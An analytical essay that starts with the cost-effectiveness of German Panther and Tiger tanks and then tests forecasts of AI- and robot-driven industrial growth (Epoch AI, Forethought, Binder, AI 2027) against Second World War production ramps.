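The best argument for building expensive tanks comes from Germany's fighter aircraft of 1944. From 1942 on, Germany's enemies produced at least four times as many munitions as it did, so it could not have won on numbers whatever it built. If crews, fuel and steel were scarcer than factory capacity, the right measure was the fighting power Germany got from each crew, litre of fuel and ton of steel.

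On this test the Panther does well in some ways and badly in others. The table shows what each tank required, with a Panzer IV as 1:

| | Panther | Tiger |
|---|---|---|
| Price without weapons | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Crew | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weight | 1.8 | 2.3 |

All three tanks had a crew of five, so where trained crews were the limit, any improvement in the tank was worth having. Thick frontal armour also helped to keep experienced men alive. The argument from price is nearly as strong, because a Panther needed to be only 1.13 times as effective as a Panzer IV under the linear law, or 1.28 times under the square law, to justify its higher price. Its gun and armour almost certainly made it that much more effective.

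The case for the Panther is weaker when steel and fuel are considered. Using weight as a rough guide to the steel in each tank, a Panther had to be 1.8 times as effective as a Panzer IV under the linear law, and more than three times as effective under the square law, to justify the extra steel. It also burned far more fuel per kilometre, so building Panthers could save fuel only if a few of them did the work of many lighter tanks.

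Breakdowns could cancel the advantage. Suppose a working Panther was twice as effective as a working Panzer IV. For the same money, Panthers would be the better choice under the linear law if they were ready for action at least 57 per cent as often as Panzer IVs. Under the square law the threshold is 80 per cent. The Panthers at Kursk, with 10 of 200 ready after less than a week, were probably below both thresholds. By the spring of 1944 the tank was much more dependable, so the case for it was stronger.

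The Tiger's price is harder to justify. It would have had to be 2.4 times as effective as a Panzer IV under the linear law and nearly six times as effective under the square law. It may have been that effective with the best crews in good defensive positions, but the tank alone does not explain their successes. It was also too heavy for many bridges and very hard to tow, so a retreating army often had to destroy Tigers that had only broken down.

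## Forecasts of automated production tested against the wartime cases

No country has yet carried out an automated mobilization, a ramp in which AI and robots do most of the planning and factory work, so several forecasters have turned to the Second World War for similar cases. This method, called reference-class forecasting, starts from the range of outcomes in similar past cases before considering what is special about the new one. For example, the time that similar bridges took to build includes delays from unexpected problems, which a planner would miss by adding up the time for each task. The forecast depends heavily on which cases count as similar.

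The wartime ramps are a reasonable check on forecasts of the first few years, when people would mostly be converting existing factories. They are poor evidence about what could happen later if robots built more robots and factories, and the most dramatic forecasts depend on that later stage.

### Epoch AI's six cases

Working for the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They collected six cases in which a jump in demand made an industry expand, and compared yearly growth before and after. A figure of 2 means that output doubled each year. The last column divides growth after the shock by growth before it:

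| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

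Denain and Rivière use an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2, the range of what they call the most comparable cases. The lowest and highest values both come from the three wartime weapons. Output of four-legged robots was about 81,000 in 2025 and has been doubling every 10 months. The acceleration would shorten that doubling time to between 5 and 8 months. For robot arms, drones and wheeled robots, which are more mature products, they estimate an accelerated doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

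The Soviet figure of 1.91 matches the average growth in Harrison's tank counts between 1941 and 1943, so it combines a year in which output nearly quadrupled with one in which it fell slightly. The drone figure of 32 per cent a year also looks wrong. Denain and Rivière write that production of these drones started in small workshops and passed 2 million a year, which could not have happened at that rate in so short a war. The figure is close to the growth rate of world drone output, so it probably covers all drones.

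Germany is missing from the list, and adding it would lower the range. By Harrison's counts, German output of combat aircraft grew 1.33-fold a year in 1940–42 and 1.71-fold in 1942–44, an acceleration of 1.3. Growth in tank output hardly changed, and gun output grew more slowly after 1942. Dating the German shock to 1939 instead of 1942 would give a different answer, which is a problem for the method because a forecaster has to decide when the shock came before measuring its effect.

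In the worked example, the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoid robots a year. Three years later they are making 10 to 30 million a year. Much of this rise comes from the assumed starting pace, a doubling every nine months, which would bring annual output to about 3 million even without a shock.

Denain and Rivière then check the result against what would limit production. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output of some types would supply only about 500,000 robots a year. On this approach, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 seems clearly achievable and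 5 to 10 million plausible, a lower estimate than the one from the historical cases.

All these estimates assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière forecast robot production but mostly leave aside robots that build robots. This makes their comparison with the war fairer, but it also means the comparison does not describe an automated mobilization.

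### Converted car factories

Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* relies more directly on wartime conversion. He notes that car companies switched to making aircraft and tanks within a few years, and says they could switch to robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing about 1.5 tonnes. If half of that weight went into 80-kilogram robots instead, the factories could make about 850 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it might take less than five years. But weight is a crude measure of factory work, since a humanoid robot has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car.

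In the comments on *How quickly could robots scale up?* on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo used wartime aircraft production as his base rate. After a quick look at the data, he guessed that robot output might grow tenfold a year even without advanced AI, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. Todd replied that nobody had quite managed that in the war, but he understated the gap. American combat aircraft output rose about 25-fold between 1940 and 1944, while Kokotajlo's guess requires a 100,000-fold rise over five years. American tank output did grow almost ninefold a year for two years, but from a very low base.

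*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, also relies on wartime factory conversion. An appendix describes how car factories switched to making planes and tanks. In the scenario, a similar conversion happens about five times faster because superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human expert, directs the work. The converted factories make robots, and the robots help to build better factories, which make better robots. The wartime comparison covers only the start of this process. For the later growth, the appendix notes that a car factory produces about its own weight in cars within a year, and that plants and insects can double in weeks. Economic growth in the scenario speeds up about 30-fold, which would turn a doubling every twenty years into one every eight months.

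The factor of five is a guess, as is more or less acknowledged in a footnote in the appendix. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles, according to Denain and Rivière. At five times that speed, clearing out the old machines and installing and testing the new ones would take seven to nine weeks. The comparison with a car factory's weight is even weaker, because the factory produces cars rather than more factories, and its steel comes from elsewhere.

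The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since published *AI 2040*, a scenario it describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The economy still roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A reader of the announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 1.3 years, despite negotiated limits on robot production. The group evidently does not think very fast industrial growth needs a wartime rush.

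### Forethought's tenfold rise

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three future stages of production. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through cameras they wear and telling them what to do next. In the second, robots replace the workers. The third is manufacturing with microscopic machines, which has no wartime parallel.

Forethought expects the first stage to raise physical output about tenfold, and the summary of *The Industrial Explosion* says this could happen "within a few years". Forethought gets this figure by multiplying three rough estimates. Bringing every manual worker up to the level of the best would double output, running every firm as well as the best would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

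No whole economy in the wartime record came close to this. Munitions workers in Germany and the Soviet Union became two or three times as productive, and governments moved millions of people into war work. But American national income, which is only a rough comparison because it includes services, rose by just 59 per cent between 1940 and 1944, and Soviet income fell. Weapons output rose so steeply because governments diverted workers and materials from the rest of the economy. Forethought's three factors all concern labour, but ten times the output also requires roughly ten times the steel and power.

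The tripling from better-run firms is also doubtful. The physicist Damon Binder writes in Part 3 of his technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* that the 90th-percentile plant in a typical industry produces only about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close about a third of that gap. If better management raised output by 50 per cent instead of tripling it, Forethought's tenfold rise would become sixfold, and with Binder's smaller gain it would be less than fivefold. The sources measure productivity differently, so neither result is a proper correction, but they show how much Forethought's figure depends on the assumed gain from management.

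For the robot stage, Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, which must be an error). At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce their own value in new equipment, and AI management might cut this to a year or less. The other method compares a robot's earnings with its cost. A robot that works day and night as well as a good worker might cost $100,000 and do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories to make the robots would lengthen this to one or two years, and cheaper AI planning would shorten it again to about one.

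Forethought calls this a rough note in which it has less confidence. The main text suggests a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". By comparison, the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

### How input-output tables give a yearly doubling

Binder (2026), who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a more careful method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article for AI Frontiers. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, though he thinks current systems are not close to it. He then asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work but technology otherwise stood still.

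He starts from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and after 1945 military planners used them to study how fast industry could mobilize again. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the mathematics. If an economy reinvests everything it makes, its output *x* must satisfy

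*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *A* is the inputs that each industry uses up, *D* is the replacement of worn-out equipment, *K* is the equipment and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output, and *g* is the growth rate. With only one industry, *A*, *D* and *K* are ordinary numbers. Suppose a dollar of output uses up 40 cents of inputs, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires 80 cents of capital. Then 1 = 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.8*g*, so *g* is 0.625 and output doubles every 1.1 years.

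The calculation for the whole economy gives similar results. Binder's "emergency" case has every plant working around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization. The table adds further costs one at a time:

| Emergency case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| With the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| With doubled mining and fuel costs | 0.70 | 1.0 |
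| With time to build plants | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| With some output going to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 |

These rates apply only once the composition of the economy has changed. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 per cent of American output today to 17 per cent in the fastest-growing economy. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change and finds that energy output, which Binder considers the best single measure of the economy's size, would take about four years to double and about two more to double again.

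Binder's forecast is the most useful of these because readers can check every step, but it is narrower than its headline suggests. Moorhouse interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). A reader who recommended the interview on a forum thought the analyses showed that such growth was possible, but wrote that they "say very little about its likelihood".

### Stock against flow

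The wartime figures and the robot forecasts both show a doubling time of about a year. The wartime figures measure annual weapons output, whereas Forethought and Binder describe growth in a stock of machines that build more machines.

Suppose that a government doubles tank output every year by converting car plants, until after three years there are none left to convert. Meanwhile a robot industry starts with 100 robots, and each robot, with the machinery around it, builds one more robot a year:

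| Year | Tanks built | Robots built | Robots at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 4 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 400 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

Growth in tank output and robot output looks the same for the first three years. In the fourth year, tank output stops growing because its growth came from factories outside the industry. Robot output keeps doubling as long as materials and power last, because robots, unlike tanks, can build more of themselves.

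An army can send every tank to the front without lowering next year's output, but sending robots slows the growth of the stock, because robots that leave the factories no longer build robots. If half of each year's new robots went to the army, the factory stock would grow by only 50% a year and take 1.7 years to double. Binder's full model gives nearly the same result, a doubling every 20 months if the economy reinvests half of its output.

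The closest wartime parallel to robots building robots is the investment that came before the ramps. German industry began an investment boom in 1936–37, years before its weapons output peaked. During the Soviet ramp, gross investment fell to zero, so the country was using up its capital when its weapons output rose fastest. A wartime growth rate therefore cannot confirm a forecast of self-building machines, even when the two rates match.

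Conversion was very important in the war but hardly matters in Binder's model, where reusing existing buildings and machines brings forward the first doubling of energy output by a few months at most. This is because much of the surplus capital is housing, and most of the rest is used to make things people need. But Binder's planner never lets consumption fall below its present level, whereas total Soviet consumption halved between 1940 and 1942. A government willing to cut consumption that far could gain more from conversion than he estimates, at least for a while.

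### Limits that automation would ease

Every country in the war ran short of workers, and Germany filled a third of its armaments jobs with foreigners, many of them forced labourers. Binder's case for fast growth rests on removing this limit. Companies today don't build a second factory if they can't staff it, but an automated economy could build both the factory and the machines to staff it.

Labour may matter less at the start. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need only 40,000 to 120,000 operators, and about 40,000 people to build the plants. A rich country could find that many people without robots. Automation would help later, when the expansion reached mines, power stations and the rest of industry.

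Automation should make training much easier. Junkers had to train many new workers every year, but a plant can keep a robot's skills when it replaces the robot, and software that has learned a job in one plant can run in all the others. If one plant needs far more hours than another to build the same tank, as happened in the Soviet Union in 1942, AI managers with access to both plants' records should be able to find the cause quickly.

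Managers' learning explains much of the fall in hours at Junkers and Boeing. It should also spread faster with AI, which might take over much of the office planning behind it. It is less clear how much AI could learn without building anything. Ilzetzki found the largest productivity gains in plants already short of capacity, which suggests that managers found better methods under pressure to produce.

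These gains may be worth less than the wartime evidence implies. Learning curves for weapons mostly measured labour hours, but in an automated economy labour is cheap and equipment is scarce. Binder finds that labour savings then add little to growth. Larger contributions come only from getting more output from the same machines and materials.

### Limits that may remain

Binder expects even large increases in the cost of materials to slow growth only slightly, because mining is about 1 per cent of output. This is probably right over a decade, but over two or three years a shortage of even a cheap part can stop a production line. Speer's ministry set up a special organization for ball bearings and similar parts for this reason, and a shortage of precision reducers could hold up robot production in the same way. Replying to comments on his essay, Todd mentioned a suggestion he had seen that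 batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's present lithium output.

Machine tools raise the same difficulty. In Binder's model of the transition, machinery output doubles within months because machinery starts as such a small share of the economy. But the model divides the economy into only 71 sectors, so it cannot show a shortage of one kind of machine, such as the grinders that finish gears.

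Energy is the slowest part of the model, since power stations are expensive and the economy already uses so much electricity. Fossil fuels would not support the growth for long, because building up an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil. With nuclear power or with solar panels and batteries, the economy in the emergency case would double every 1.4 or 1.5 years, before allowing for construction time or consumption. Weapons also need energy to operate once they are built. In September 1944, Germany built more fighters than ever but had almost no fuel to fly them.

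New plants also take time to come into use, and faster growth makes the wait more costly. Suppose that capital can produce new capital at a rate of *k* a year but that each addition takes *L* years to start working. The growth rate *g* is then the solution of

*g* = *k* × e^(−*gL*)

With *k* at 0.8 and a delay of six months, the economy grows at a rate of 0.59. Doubling *k* to 1.6 raises the rate only to 0.98. AI could eliminate the wait for permits, and round-the-clock crews could build faster, but Binder accepts that some delays are physical, such as the time concrete takes to harden and furnace linings take to cure.

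Design changes may limit production more than any of the forecasts allow. Soviet factories sped up partly by building the same few weapons for years, and Heinkel fell behind after the air ministry repeatedly changed its product. Binder avoids the problem by holding technology fixed. In *AI 2027*, converted factories produce ever more sophisticated robots and factories, which means constant product changes during the fastest possible growth. General-purpose robots might switch products with much less disruption than a 1940s assembly line, but special tools, suppliers' parts and tests would still have to change with the design.

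Users also have to want what the factories make and be able to keep it working. Binder expects an automated state to need ever fewer soldiers, which would prevent the kind of shortage of trained crews that crippled the German air force. The machines would still need repairs. A commenter on Todd's essay points out that a car running 20 hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles and need about 22 times as much maintenance as an ordinary American car. He had service technicians in mind. Capable robots could do the work instead, but robots doing repairs would not be building anything. Factory automation also cannot help an army predict which weapons an enemy will learn to counter.

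### Is the wartime comparison too fast or too slow?

People remember the Soviet and German ramps because output rose so much, so using them as precedents biases the comparison towards fast growth. None of Epoch AI's six cases is a country that tried to expand production and failed. Each case also covers a single product. Between 1941 and 1943, Soviet tank output grew 1.91-fold a year, but by Goldsmith's estimates the value of all Soviet munitions grew only 1.28-fold a year.

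Modern weapons are also more complicated than those of the 1940s, with electronics and sensors that depend on long chains of specialized suppliers. Yet even for shells, which are among the simplest weapons, American and European output grew only 1.7-fold a year after the shock of the war in Ukraine. That may reflect peacetime budgets more than technical difficulty. By contrast, Ukrainian demand took small drones from workshops to mass production without large factories. The speed of a future ramp may therefore depend on whether armies want weapons more like drones or more like fighter aircraft.

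Another reason for caution is that, according to Binder's historical tables, the rate at which American industry could copy itself if labour were free has more than halved since 1947, because modern methods use more machinery per unit of output. Binder draws the optimistic conclusion that an automated economy with cheap robot labour could return to older methods for goods such as aluminium, which together with other changes could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. Older methods would help with metal and electricity, but hardly with computer chips, because no factory made them in 1947.

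Robots, however, can work without rest or meals. In Binder's model, with robot and computer costs included, moving from today's working patterns to round-the-clock operation raises the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.79, or by about 40 per cent. This gain is large but far smaller than the fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027*, which also depends on better management. Todd guesses that superintelligence could help by a factor of 2 to 10. The wartime cases cannot narrow that range because every wartime plant had human managers.

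The wartime ramps also stopped for reasons that might not apply again. The Soviet government had pushed mobilization so far by 1942 that civilians were starving, and bombing and lost territory ended the German ramp while output was still rising. Robots don't need food, but automated factories would be just as easy to bomb.

These objections apply at different times. Shortages of parts and slow construction would limit production from the start, while tireless labour and shared skills would help little until many capable robots exist. A sceptical speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot that can really replace a person and the production of 100 million or a billion of them. That is slower than the wartime ramps would suggest, and he thinks even the prototype is a long way off.
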